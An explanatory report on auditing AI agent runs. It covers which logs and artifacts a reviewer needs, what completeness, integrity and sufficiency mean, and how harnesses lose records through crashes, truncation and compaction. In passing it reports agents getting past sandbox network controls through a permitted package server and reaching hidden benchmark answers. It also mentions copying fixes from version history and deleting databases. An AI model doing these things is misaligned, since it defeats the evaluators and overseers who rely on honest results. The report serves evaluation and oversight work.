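# Checking that an AI agent's logs and output files are complete enough for independent review

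## What an agent run records and what "complete" means

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a file editor, and reading what they return. Developers and evaluators commonly run agents in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where the tool calls take effect. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first prompt to the final grade or failure. The sandbox often no longer exists after the run, so people who were not there have to judge the result from a log of what happened and some files.

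Most agent benchmarks report only whether each task passed or failed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this result alone can overstate or understate an agent's ability. An agent may fix a bug by finding the repair in the repository's version history, or fail a task because somebody forgot to install a tool. They recommend reading the logs, but this helps only if the logs contain what the reader needs. They name missing context (instructions, actions, outcomes) as the most common obstacle to log analysis.

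### One run, step by step

Kirgis and colleagues divide a run into inputs (everything the agent starts with), execution (the loop in which it works) and outputs (its submission and the grading). For example, suppose an agent is given a task from SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of bugs in real code repositories. It receives a bug report for the Python library SymPy and a container with a copy of the repository. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* gives a sample answer to this task, a one-line change that adds an error type to a list.

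The agent's inputs come from several sources, so reconstructing exactly what it saw can be difficult. The benchmark supplies the bug report and the starting state of the container. The scaffold, which is Kirgis and colleagues' term for the prompts, tools and loop logic around the model, adds the list of tools and the stopping conditions. The model provider may add a system prompt. Other software hosts the container, tracks the model calls and handles grading. These layers overlap in practice, so "harness" will mean the code that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and records what happened, whichever package it ships in. The harness logs the instructions available to it, which may not be all the instructions the agent received.

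A run begins when the harness sends the model a request containing the instructions and a description of the tools. The model's reply may contain text, reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or edit a file. The harness, not the model, carries out the call in the sandbox, captures the text it returns, and includes that text in the next request to the model.

Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, the log format of a framework for running agents in sandboxes, gives a small example. A user asks for a file called hello.txt with a greeting in it. The next step of the log holds the model's message, its reasoning, and a call to a file-writing tool with the path and the greeting as arguments. The tool's output, "File created successfully", follows. The call and the output are both labeled "call_1", so a reader can match them. The step ends with token counts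 of 520 in and 80 out.

The SymPy repair would take more rounds than that, perhaps a search, a look at the file, an edit and a test run. After the edit, the log holds the edit command and the tool's reply, while the changed file is on the container's disk. A message that the file exists doesn't include its contents, so a reviewer who needs them may have to get them another way.

Reviewers may need the exact wording of tool output. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) mentions a safety benchmark, AgentHarm, whose error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed only afterwards that this had revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. No one could have found this in a log that recorded the errors without their text.

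Even a full log may not be a direct record of the run. For the coding agent OpenHands, Harbor converts the agent's own event files after the run, so the reviewer reads a converted version. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for every call that ended in an error, according to its *Log Files* documentation. The log still contains the run's messages, but for most calls it lacks the exact data that passed between harness and provider.

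The outputs come after the agent stops or reaches a step limit, timeout or cost cap. In SWE-bench, the submission is a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, together with the task's identifier and the model's name. In a separate stage, again inside a container, the grading code applies the patch to the repository and runs the repository's tests. It saves five files for each task: the patch it applied, the script that ran the tests, everything the tests printed, a log of the grading, and a short report with the result. A task counts as resolved if the required tests pass.

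Some runs end with no score and no report file because the patch did not apply, the container did not start, or time ran out. According to SWE-bench's guide, the progress line can still show "0 failed" in these cases, because it counts harness crashes, not tasks the harness could not grade. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision alongside the submission, since graders make mistakes too.

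Any other file that a reviewer might want must be set up to be copied out of the sandbox. Harbor's *Artifact Collection* explains that Harbor copies one standard folder and any other paths listed in the task or job settings, then writes a manifest recording whether each copy succeeded. A failed copy does not fail the run, so a run can have a score but lack a file that a reviewer later needs to check it.

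Two words will recur. The record is the log that the harness writes, with its prompts, model replies, tool calls and tool outputs. An artifact is a file or final state that the run produces and that a reviewer may need. (Kirgis and colleagues use "artifact" more broadly, for every component of a log.) The SymPy run sorts like this:

| Item | Where it originates | What writes it down | Log or artifact |
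|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report and instructions | Benchmark | Harness | Log |
| Tool list and limits | Scaffold | Harness | Log |
| Message, reasoning, tool call | Model | Harness | Log |
| Tool output | Sandbox | Harness | Log |
| Changed source file | Tool call in the sandbox | Editing tool, on the container's disk | Artifact |
| Submitted patch | Agent | Harness | Artifact |
| Test output and result report | Tests and grader | Grading code | Artifact |
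| Score | Grader | Harness | Log |

The first four rows draw on four different sources, but the third column is the same for each because one program, the harness, records them all. If the harness drops an entry, nothing else in an ordinary set-up would necessarily detect the omission. The exception is a run with a ledger, which is a second log of the same events written by a process that the harness does not control.

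### Four properties of a record

People can mean several things when they call a log "complete", and financial auditors have separate names for two of them. *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2019), a standard on identifying the risk of errors in accounts, distinguishes occurrence, which means that the recorded events really happened, from completeness, which means that every event that should be recorded has been. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies both terms to agents, and calls a record complete when it contains every event of the kind it covers in the period it covers.

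The words "of its kind" in that definition matter because a log can contain every tool call but none of the network connections those calls opened. Such a log is complete only as a list of tool calls, so anyone who calls it complete has to say which list they mean.

A log can contain only events that happened and still be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent whose log correctly shows it querying customer records and then sending an email. The log omits that the agent had first tried to send a different email, that a policy check had blocked it, and that a person approved the reworded second attempt. An auditor cannot tell from the two logged entries whether the run was clean or included a retry that got around the policy. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of a run's phases that the log covers, but they acknowledge that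 this measure does not by itself distinguish a phase that never took place from one that nobody recorded.

A log can also contain events that never happened. Suppose a harness writes an entry for a test run, loses contact with its log store before the confirmation arrives, and writes the entry again. The log then includes every real event but shows two test runs where there was only one, so a reviewer who counts the test runs will get the wrong number.

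Integrity is a third property, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. Nian and colleagues call it foundational, because a log that someone has quietly altered can seem to have all the other properties. But integrity doesn't guarantee the others. In a teaching example that Zhao constructed, the agent's log is signed, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, and everything verifies. The log lists three outgoing emails with attachments. The mail gateway, a separate system that all external email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. Perhaps the agent sent the fourth by a path that the log doesn't cover, or the entry for it went missing. Or somebody at the firm sent it by hand from the shared account, in which case the agent's log was complete. The signature would verify in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell which one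 occurred.

A log can also be complete but lack integrity for routine reasons. For example, Inspect lets users correct scores after a manual review. A log with one corrected score still has an entry for every task, but it no longer matches what the harness first wrote, even though the correction may be an improvement. Inspect's own editing functions keep an audit trail of such changes, but a plain text file edited by hand would not have one.

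The fourth property is sufficiency. A record is sufficient for a particular claim if it contains what is needed to settle it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes each call an agent made to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The log may list every call, but it can't settle the claim that the agent never read a certain customer's file. The researchers describe such an action as covered but not recoverable. They measure coverage as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and, separately, recoverability as the share of required fields that survive for each action.

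Nian and colleagues also prove a short result about this. Take a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". If any field needed to apply the rule is missing from every step that could bear on it, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate", however many other events the log contains. They say the result is not deep, and it does follow almost directly from the definitions. It matters in practice because a developer usually picks a log format before the first run, and that choice already limits which questions a reviewer can answer afterwards.

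More generally, a claim is undecidable when the surviving records are consistent with it being either true or false. In another of Zhao's states of evidence, no surviving record shows an approval for an email, but the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao argues that reporting a violation there would be an error, since the email may have been approved and the record of the approval lost.

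A badly incomplete record can also be sufficient. If the claim is that an agent never used the internet, one authentic entry showing a successful download refutes it, even if half of the log is missing. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the evidence must also rule out a connection in the missing half. Zhao states this asymmetry for any claim about all of an agent's actions. It is one reason to fix the wording of a claim before asking whether the logs are good enough. Kirgis and colleagues similarly point out that the records needed depend on the question. Someone looking for capable actions may need only the execution loop, while someone deciding whether the agent cheated also needs the full instructions to know what counted as cheating.

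### The 500-task example

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A developer gives an agent 500 repair tasks like the SymPy one, the same number as in SWE-bench Verified, whose problems engineers confirmed as solvable. The agent works without internet access. Of the 500 runs, 470 leave usable records, and 300 of those pass. The developer divides 300 by 470 and reports a score of 63.8%.

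An independent reviewer would have to confirm that figure using only the logs and files the developer hands over. Repeating the division is easy, but checking the numbers that went into it is harder. The developer decided which runs were "usable" and left out 30. This is not necessarily suspicious, since Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs as an ordinary step in preparing logs, and did it themselves before analysing a set of security evaluations. Still, the choice of which runs to leave out determines the denominator. To confirm the 300 passes, the reviewer would have to check what the grader did with 300 patches, which requires that those patches and the test output still exist. To confirm "without internet access", the reviewer would have to establish that no run connected to the internet, using logs that may not record network connections at all.

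## Working out which records a claim needs

No log contains everything that happened in a run, because there is always a finer level of detail to record. When the agent in the SymPy example runs the test suite, the harness records one tool call. That call starts a process, which opens many files and may start other processes, any of which could open a network connection. A harness that recorded every process would still lack a record of which files each one read.

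The claim under review determines which kind of event the log has to cover in full. From a list of tool calls and their output, a reviewer can confirm that the agent ran the tests before submitting its patch. That list isn't enough to confirm that no run reached the internet, since a test script can open a connection without printing anything.

### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when someone has fixed four things before reaching any verdict:

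1. the policy and its version, meaning the exact rule that the agent's actions must meet
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that would settle the claim, which the reviewer must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the decision rule, which links possible evidence to a verdict.

Zhao adapted this list from auditing, where a practitioner asks before accepting an engagement whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails on the first item, so better logging would not help anyone check it. The version matters because organisations revise their rules. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes a policy identifier and a policy version in its minimal record of an event, so a later reader can find the rule in force at the time. Who wrote the record matters because a reviewer's trust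 in it depends on who could have altered it or left something out. Agreeing on the decision rule in advance prevents either side from changing the standard after seeing the evidence.

For a claim that every action in scope meets a policy, Zhao allows three verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. In all other cases it is undecidable, and the reviewer has to name the missing record.

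Some violations are omissions, such as failing to get a required approval. To contradict a claim by showing that an approval is missing, the reviewer needs the log where it would appear, and that log must be complete for the relevant period.

Computer scientists were working on how to handle the parts of a check that a log leaves undecided well before AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) gives an algorithm for checking privacy rules, including parts of the US health-privacy rule HIPAA, against incomplete logs. The algorithm checks as much of the policy as the current log allows, then outputs the rest as a smaller policy to check when more of the log arrives. This is more useful than a result of "undecidable" because the reviewer learns what to ask for.

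### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao demonstrates the method on the teaching example used earlier for the cases of the unlogged fourth email and the lost approval. A firm's agent reads a folder, summarises it and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as the claim that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to an outside address in March, it complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7.

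P-7 requires a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it doesn't cover emails without attachments and it lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient together. A customer who read only the original sentence might not have expected either of these.

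Three systems keep records that bear on the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs the deliveries. Zhao then varies which of these records the reviewer has.

In state A, the reviewer has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The reviewer can't tell whether the March claim is true, because the configuration shows what the agent could do but contains no emails.

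In state B, all three records are consistent for one email. The server logged a person's approval for one recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged a delivery with the same recipient and attachment hash four seconds later. This email complied with P-7, but the March claim lacks support until somebody matches every other delivery to a grant.

In state C, the agent has emailed a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat interface but names no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no grant that covers the email. This one email contradicts the whole March claim. The confirmation doesn't change this, because P-7 requires a grant and the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. The verdict shows only that the approval P-7 requires did not exist, and the user may still have meant to send the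 email.

In state D, the email's approval may have been recorded in the hour of the server's log that the firm lost. As in state C, no surviving record contains a grant, but here the grant log is incomplete, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

State E is the fourth email, which is missing from the agent's signed log. Here too, a reviewer can't reach a verdict until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent the email.

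Zhao did not test the method on a real agent. The chapter proposes a test in which researchers would start from complete records with known violations, delete some of the records, and count how often reviewers reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" where that is correct. The case shows that the definitions are workable, but someone would need to run this test to find out how reliably people apply them.

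### The same worksheet for "no internet access"

Zhao sets out these choices on a worksheet. The table below condenses the worksheet and fills in a second column for the developer's claim about the 500 repair tasks. To make the example more realistic, suppose the sandbox is allowed to contact one internal server for software packages.

| Field | The March emails | The 500 repair tasks |
|---|---|---|
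| Claim as stated | "A person approves every external email" | "The agent works without internet access" |
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a person approves a grant naming recipient and attachment before sending | Network policy, version 1: the sandbox exchanges data only with the model relay and the package server, and the model provider's own web tools stay off |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments to outside addresses, 1–31 March | Every connection from the sandbox and every model request, in all 500 runs, from the first prompt to submission |
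| Records and writers | Agent log (agent), grant log (authorization server), delivery log (mail gateway) | Tool calls (harness), connection log (a gateway outside the sandbox), model requests (relay or provider), firewall settings and tests (infrastructure team) |
| Contradicted if | One email in scope has no grant in a complete grant log | One authentic entry shows a forbidden connection or a web search by the provider |
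| Supported if | The delivery log is complete and every delivery has a valid grant | The connection and request logs cover all 500 runs, no traffic could bypass them, and they show no violation |
| Result | Contradicted | Undecidable from a harness log that shows no violation |
| Out of reach | What the approver understood | What the agent did inside a permitted service |

The policy row needs care because "without internet access" can mean several things, including only that nobody told the agent to go online. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from workspace agents, the containers allow outbound internet access, although the tasks do not instruct agents to use it. An instruction to stay offline, or the lack of an instruction to go online, is not evidence that a run stayed offline.

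The row also has to cover model requests, because some model providers run web search on their own servers. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that this traffic never passes through the sandbox's proxy, the program that forwards permitted connections. A complete log of the sandbox's connections could therefore be empty even though the agent had read search results. In their grading system, a separate relay carries the model requests and blocks such tools by default.

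The proxy records where a connection goes but not what it carries. The package server is a permitted destination, so its address would look harmless in the log whatever the agent did there. According to Houlamy and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past network controls through a package server that they had permission to reach. To rule this out, the reviewer would need the server's own logs. If those logs don't exist, the claim should cover only which connections were made, not what passed through them.

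The developer needs something other than the harness to write the connection log, because Zhao proves that a log written only by the audited party can never support a claim of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one possible source of such a log. Permitted traffic leaves each sandbox through a shared service outside it, which keeps logs that attribute requests to individual sandboxes. Only permitted traffic reaches this service, so a policy that also forbade attempts at other connections would need a log from the component that blocks them.

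Tests of the boundary can add to this evidence. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which has agents rebuild software without seeing its source code, tests the file-permission boundary under the agent's own user account before a run. If an isolation check fails, the run is invalid and doesn't count against the model. Unlike a settings file, such a test shows that the setting worked at least once, though not that it remained in force until the run ended.

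The scope row includes all 500 runs, although only 470 left usable records. A gateway's log might cover the other 30, since it doesn't depend on the harness. If those runs aren't in the gateway's log either, the developer could limit the claim to the 470 runs used to compute the score, but should say so.

In *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that work over several sessions, the researchers narrowed a claim to fit their evidence. They prompted agents not to make network calls, but the container needed a network connection to reach the model. They wrote "We do not claim network isolation" and claimed only that the hidden answers were absent from the container's files.

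An audit of the first set of runs had found that agents could reach the answers, so the researchers stopped using those results as evidence and no longer trusted a log field reading "0 contamination". Instead, they planted a file outside the container and confirmed that the agent could not read it. An automatic scan of the new runs flagged some possible leaks, but the researchers traced the ones they inspected to text that the agent was allowed to see. They reported no evidence that an agent had read a hidden file, but explicitly did not claim that the scan had found no possible leaks.

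### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Once the worksheet names the records, a reviewer can ask how much of them is there. Nian and colleagues define four measures for this, two for individual actions and two for the phases of a run. The first two put the earlier distinction between covered and recoverable actions into formulas:

- Action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one surviving field ÷ all relevant actions
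- Record fidelity = the average, over the actions that the log covers, of required fields that survive ÷ required fields

Suppose one of the 500 runs made 40 network requests. For each request, the reviewer wants five fields: the time, the process that made it, the destination address, the amount of data and whether it succeeded. The log contains 36 of the requests, with an average of four of the five fields for each. The action coverage rate is 36/40, or 0.90, and the record fidelity is 4/5, or 0.80. Fidelity covers only the 36 logged requests. Across all 40, the log has 144 of the 200 fields the reviewer wants, or 72%.

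These figures don't show which fields are missing, and that can matter more than how many. If the losses are spread evenly over the five fields, about 29 of the 36 entries still have a destination address, and a forbidden address in any of them would contradict the claim. If instead the logging code never writes the destination address and always writes the other four fields, fidelity is still 0.80, but the reviewer can't tell whether any of the requests went to the internet.

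Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1, on missing fields, covers the second case. A rule can be decided only if every field it needs appears somewhere in the combined entries for the relevant steps. The destination address appears in none of them, so the verdict is undecidable. Recording the four missing requests in the same format would raise coverage to 1.00, but the verdict would still be undecidable.

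A log can lack the records a claim needs if developers log only what a standard requires. Zhao found that a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum fields for auditing agents. They include the action that the agent requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. With only those fields, a reviewer could not check whether the agent followed a rule about who may receive email.

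The converse of the proposition does not hold. A claim can still be undecidable when every field appears in at least some of the log's entries, because one of the four missing requests might have gone to a forbidden address.

The measures are also hard to use in practice because the denominator comes from what really happened. A reviewer who has only the log sees 36 requests and can't know that there were 40. Computing the coverage rate for a real run therefore requires a second source, or a controlled test in which somebody knows the true number. Nian and colleagues also don't say what score is good enough. For the internet claim, any coverage below 100% seems inadequate, since one unrecorded connection is enough to make the claim false.

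The other two measures concern phases. Nian and colleagues divide a run into segments, each an unbroken series of steps in the same phase, such as editing, testing or waiting for approval. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of segments that a reader can identify from the log. Gap burden is the total length of the remaining segments, in steps or time. Both are needed because a log missing one of ten segments has a phase coverage of 0.90 whether that segment lasted one step or a thousand.

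Phase coverage has the same problem with its denominator. Suppose the log of a repair run shows the agent searching, editing and submitting, but not testing. If the agent never ran the tests, the run had three segments and the log covers them all, so coverage is 1.00. If the agent ran the tests but the harness failed to record it, the run had four segments and coverage is 0.75. The log is the same either way, so the reviewer can't tell which figure is right. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help, but they regard the problem as open.

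One partial solution is to list the expected events in advance and require a log entry for each. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a log format in which every safety gate gets a status of disabled, skipped, executed or not reached. An event counts as executed only if its entry points to evidence, such as a tool call. A missing entry therefore indicates a fault in the log, rather than leaving it unclear whether the event took place. A false "skipped" would still look the same as a true one.

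### Checks that only ask whether a log exists

Checking only that the developer kept a log in a recognised format is quicker than going through a worksheet, but such shortcuts can fail badly. Solozobov (2026) measured how badly in *DEMM-Bench*, a benchmark of 64 synthetic cases, each built around one decision by an agent. The cases cover eight kinds of evidence, including reasoning logs, signed delegation tokens, graphs of where data came from and logs from tool firewalls.

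Each kind appears once in each of eight conditions. The evidence is intact in one condition and damaged in the other seven, for example by removing the policy, removing the chain of approval, introducing conflicting identities or leaving only the final action. The question for every case is whether the evidence is sufficient to establish eight properties of the decision, including who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and what the agent did.

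A check overclaims when it calls the evidence sufficient although a required property is missing or unclear. (Solozobov uses "ledger" for signed or chained log entries and similar records, whoever writes them.)

| Check | Cases called sufficient | Of these, wrong | Overclaim rate over 64 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record with a valid schema exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
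| A ledger exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four standard types of document all exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes a validator for its own format | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Solozobov's property-level scorer | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Every case with a missing policy, a missing chain of approval or conflicting identities passed the first three checks. A reader would notice these gaps when trying to answer a specific question, but the log still looks normal from the outside.

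Solozobov deliberately made 56 of the 64 cases insufficient, so the 75% does not estimate how often real logs fall short. A check that approved everything would have overclaimed on 87.5% of the cases. Solozobov also wrote the fixed rules that produced the labels, and no human reviewers checked the labels. The benchmark reports perfect agreement between two labelling passes, but both applied the same rules, so this shows only that the rules give repeatable results.

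The property-level scorer is also Solozobov's own, and its result is weaker than its zero for overclaiming makes it look. The scorer returns "insufficient" by default, so it was unlikely to overclaim. It was right in 288 of 512 judgements on individual properties (56.25%), and in only 25% of judgements about what the agent did. Two of the simpler checks matched it on whole cases. The benchmark is good evidence that checking only whether a log exists is a poor test of sufficiency, but it doesn't establish that this scorer is the right replacement.

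Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, reached a similar result with a different format, which records how an organisation settled a disputed question. Brandes made 164 variants of three synthetic records, gave each variant a single defect, and ran them through schema validation, an automatic check of a record's structure. Validation rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty. Brandes also notes that a false record can pass every automatic check. Again, a single author tested their own format on defects they chose, so the result shows what validation can miss but not how often real records have these defects.

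### Records for common evaluation claims

Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to choose the goal of a log analysis first, because the goal determines the burden of proof. A few confirmed incidents may be enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. Estimating how often a behaviour changes the outcome requires reliable labels across many runs and the result of each run.

Some claims also need material that no agent log contains. Kirgis and colleagues needed the expected answers, as well as the prompts, logs and submissions, to check the fairness of tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0% on a measure that requires success in all five attempts at a task.

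The table below applies the same reasoning to claims that a reviewer of the 500 repair tasks, or a similar evaluation, might have to check. It draws on Kirgis and colleagues' list of threats to evaluations and Zhao's list of common claims about agents.

| Claim | Records it needs | A gap that can leave it undecidable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passed 300 tasks | Submitted patches, test scripts, full test output, the grader's rules and decisions | No patch or test output for some of the passes |
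| The score is 63.8% | A list of every run started, with its result or the reason for leaving it out | No reasons for the 30 excluded runs |
| No run reached the internet | Connection log from outside the sandbox, model requests, firewall settings and tests | No destination addresses |
| The agent did not copy the fix from the version history | Full instructions, starting state of the repository, tool calls with arguments and output | Commands without their arguments |
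| The failures reflect the agent's ability | Full error messages, refusals, available tools, the reason each run stopped, expected answers | Errors without their text |
| The agent did nothing destructive | Every action that changed files or outside systems, with arguments, and the final state | No record of what the agent's scripts did |
| The agent tested is the one described | Model identifier, tool definitions and versions of any controls, all from the run itself | Only a configuration file from before the run |
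| A person approved every external action | Grants that name each action's arguments, and an independent log of the actions | Only confirmations from the agent's own interface |

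## How records lose data while the agent runs

SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent then saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Every entry in the resulting log is true, but nothing in the log shows that these two messages are missing.

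In 28 runs of SWE-agent exactly as released, GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) are missing from the saved logs. At least one call is missing in 19 of the runs. The researchers found the gaps only because they also logged the model's traffic outside the harness. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls at once, and 14 included a "timeout" argument that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers could not explain the other two.

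Losing the refused calls hides what the model tried to do, but not any change to the sandbox, because SWE-agent did not carry out those calls. If a refused reply included an attempt to open the hidden tests, a reviewer would never learn of it. SWE-agent also included each refusal in its next request to the model, so the model's later steps may respond to a message that is missing from the log.

The number of misleading SWE-agent logs varied by model, as the table shows. Dai and colleagues count a log as misleading if the harness dropped model output before the end of the run or stored its own text as the model's.

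| Model | SWE-agent runs | Misleading logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 15 |

The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses were misleading. SWE-agent wrote 31 of them, and the coding tool aider wrote the other two. The overall rate is 9%, but SWE-agent's rate is 37%. Both rates are slightly low because the automatic check used to find misleading logs flagged only 15 of the 19 GPT-5.5 runs with missing calls. Including the other four would bring the total to 37 misleading logs.

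A developer who tests a harness's logging with one model can't assume it will work as well with another. In the 500-task example, logs with this fault would look normal, so the developer would count them among the 470 usable ones.

A harness can prevent this loss by saving each reply when it arrives, before checking whether the reply is acceptable, and logging any rejection as a separate entry. A reader could then tell a rejected reply from one that the model never sent. The distinction matters because a complete log can also lack text. The GPT-5.5 logs from SWE-agent, for example, contain no ordinary text from the model because it sent only tool calls.

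### Processes that die before saving the log

Harnesses often hold new log entries in memory and write them to disk in batches. If the operating system kills the harness for using too much memory, or a time limit stops it, the entries still in memory are lost. These are the latest entries, so they may include the cause of the crash.

SWE-agent rewrites its whole log file at every step, so a crash should erase little more than the latest step. Dai and colleagues still found 14 final entries missing across the 365 logs, after runs that had crashed or reached their seven-minute limit. They did not count these cases among the 33 misleading logs. Frequent saving did not preserve the refused replies, because SWE-agent never put them in the file.

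The Inspect framework saves whole runs, so it can lose more data in a crash. According to Inspect's *Handling Errors*, if an ordinary error stops an evaluation, Inspect writes a log with the status "error" that contains every completed run. If something kills the process, the status remains "started", and the log lacks the runs in progress and any completed runs that Inspect had not yet written to it.

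The number of lost runs depends partly on how many the developer runs at once, because Inspect writes completed runs to the log less often when more are running in parallel. According to its documentation, very few runs may be recoverable if a developer allows 100 simultaneous model connections for 100 tasks. A developer can reduce the risk with a command, described in Inspect's *Control Channel*, that writes all completed runs to the log immediately.

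Inspect also keeps a separate database on disk during the evaluation, and a recovery command can combine it with the incomplete log. The recovered log includes what happened in the interrupted runs before the crash. But Inspect keeps the database for only three days after the process ends, so a reviewer who asks for the data a month later will get only what had already been written to the log. The person recovering the log can also leave out the event transcript, which makes the file smaller but removes most of what a reviewer would read.

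A log status of "started" is a clear sign of a crash, but recovering the log can change that status. By default, Inspect marks interrupted runs as cancelled, gives the recovered log the status "error", and lets a later retry run them again. If the same runs hang every time, the retries can continue forever, so the developer can choose to record those runs as final errors instead. If every expected run then has a final result and Inspect can recompute the scores, the log's status becomes "success". Reviewers therefore have to check each run's error field as well as the log's status.

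### Writing the entry before acting

Database software has long protected data from crashes by writing each change to a log before applying it. Tracing tools, which record what a program does and send the record to a server, can use a similar method. W&B's *Write-ahead log* describes how this works in Weave, a tracing tool from the company Weights & Biases. By default, Weave holds trace data in memory and loses it if the process dies. With the write-ahead log turned on:

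1. Weave appends each item to a file on disk, with a separate file for each process.
2. A background program reads the files and sends their contents to the server.
3. Weave deletes a file once the server has its contents.
4. After a crash, Weave finds any leftover files the next time it starts and sends them.

This only works if the disk outlasts the crash. Weave puts the files in the program's working directory, so if that directory is inside a container, deleting the container deletes the files. W&B recommends the feature for containers that the system may shut down without warning, but the developer would also need to put the directory on permanent storage in that case.

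Weave's log protects an entry after the program has created it. To make sure the entry exists, the harness has to write it before acting. Under write-before-act logging, the harness saves a start marker with the full tool call, waits until the marker is safely stored, and then runs the call. When the call returns, the harness saves an end marker with the output.

Suppose the harness runs out of memory while the agent in the SymPy example is running the tests. If the harness logs calls only after they finish, the log ends with the edit, and the agent appears never to have started the tests. With a start marker, a reviewer can see that the harness was about to run them. A reviewer can interpret the markers as follows, provided that the harness always writes them in this order:

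| Markers in the log | What happened |
|---|---|
| Neither, at the end of the log | The harness did not start another call |
| Start only | The call may have run fully, partly or not at all |
| Start and end | The call ended and the harness received its output |
| End only | The log has lost an entry |

If the log has only a start marker for a call, a saved copy of the sandbox may show whether the call took effect. If the call was an edit, the reviewer can check whether the file changed. A call that sent data to an outside server may leave nothing in the sandbox to check.

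Saving a log entry before every action slows each step, because the harness has to wait for storage. Once the operating system has received an entry, it survives if the harness crashes, but a power failure can still destroy it unless the harness also waits for the disk to confirm the write.

### Shortened tool outputs

A test suite can print thousands of lines. Harnesses often shorten such output before sending it to the model, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. A reviewer may need the full version to see which tests failed, or the shortened version to see what text the model had received when it chose its next step.

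Dai and colleagues found that cline, another coding tool, sometimes logged more than the model received and sometimes less. In some runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, cline cut tool outputs to 8,000 characters for the model but kept the full text in its log. A reader of those logs could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored an error message near the end of a long output, when the model had never received it. In 6 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, cline sent the model a long file but saved only an abridged copy in the log.

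A marker such as "[truncated]" where the text was cut at least lets the reader see that some is missing. Without one, the reader may mistake the shortened output for the full output. It is better to save the full text once, as a separate file, and to log its original length and exactly which part the model received. This can take little extra storage. Inspect already stores large blocks of repeated text only once and also compresses its logs, which made logs from typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

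### Compaction

During a long run, the conversation can become too long for the model to process. Many harnesses then replace the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. If the harness's log is just a copy of the current conversation, compaction removes the original messages from the log too.

Even if the harness logs the original messages separately, the reviewer needs to know when the model stopped seeing them and what was in the summary that replaced them. Suppose the first message includes an instruction not to use the internet, the summary omits it, and the agent downloads a file 300 steps later. The reviewer needs the summary to tell whether the agent ignored the instruction or no longer had it.

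A log may lack the summary of the conversation. Both aider logs that Dai and colleagues counted as misleading omit the output of a model call that summarised the conversation, because aider kept that output only in memory.

Compaction can happen several times in one run. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs developed for reading the logs of long runs. The paper demonstrates the tool on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief, and the harness compacted the main agent's conversation eight times.

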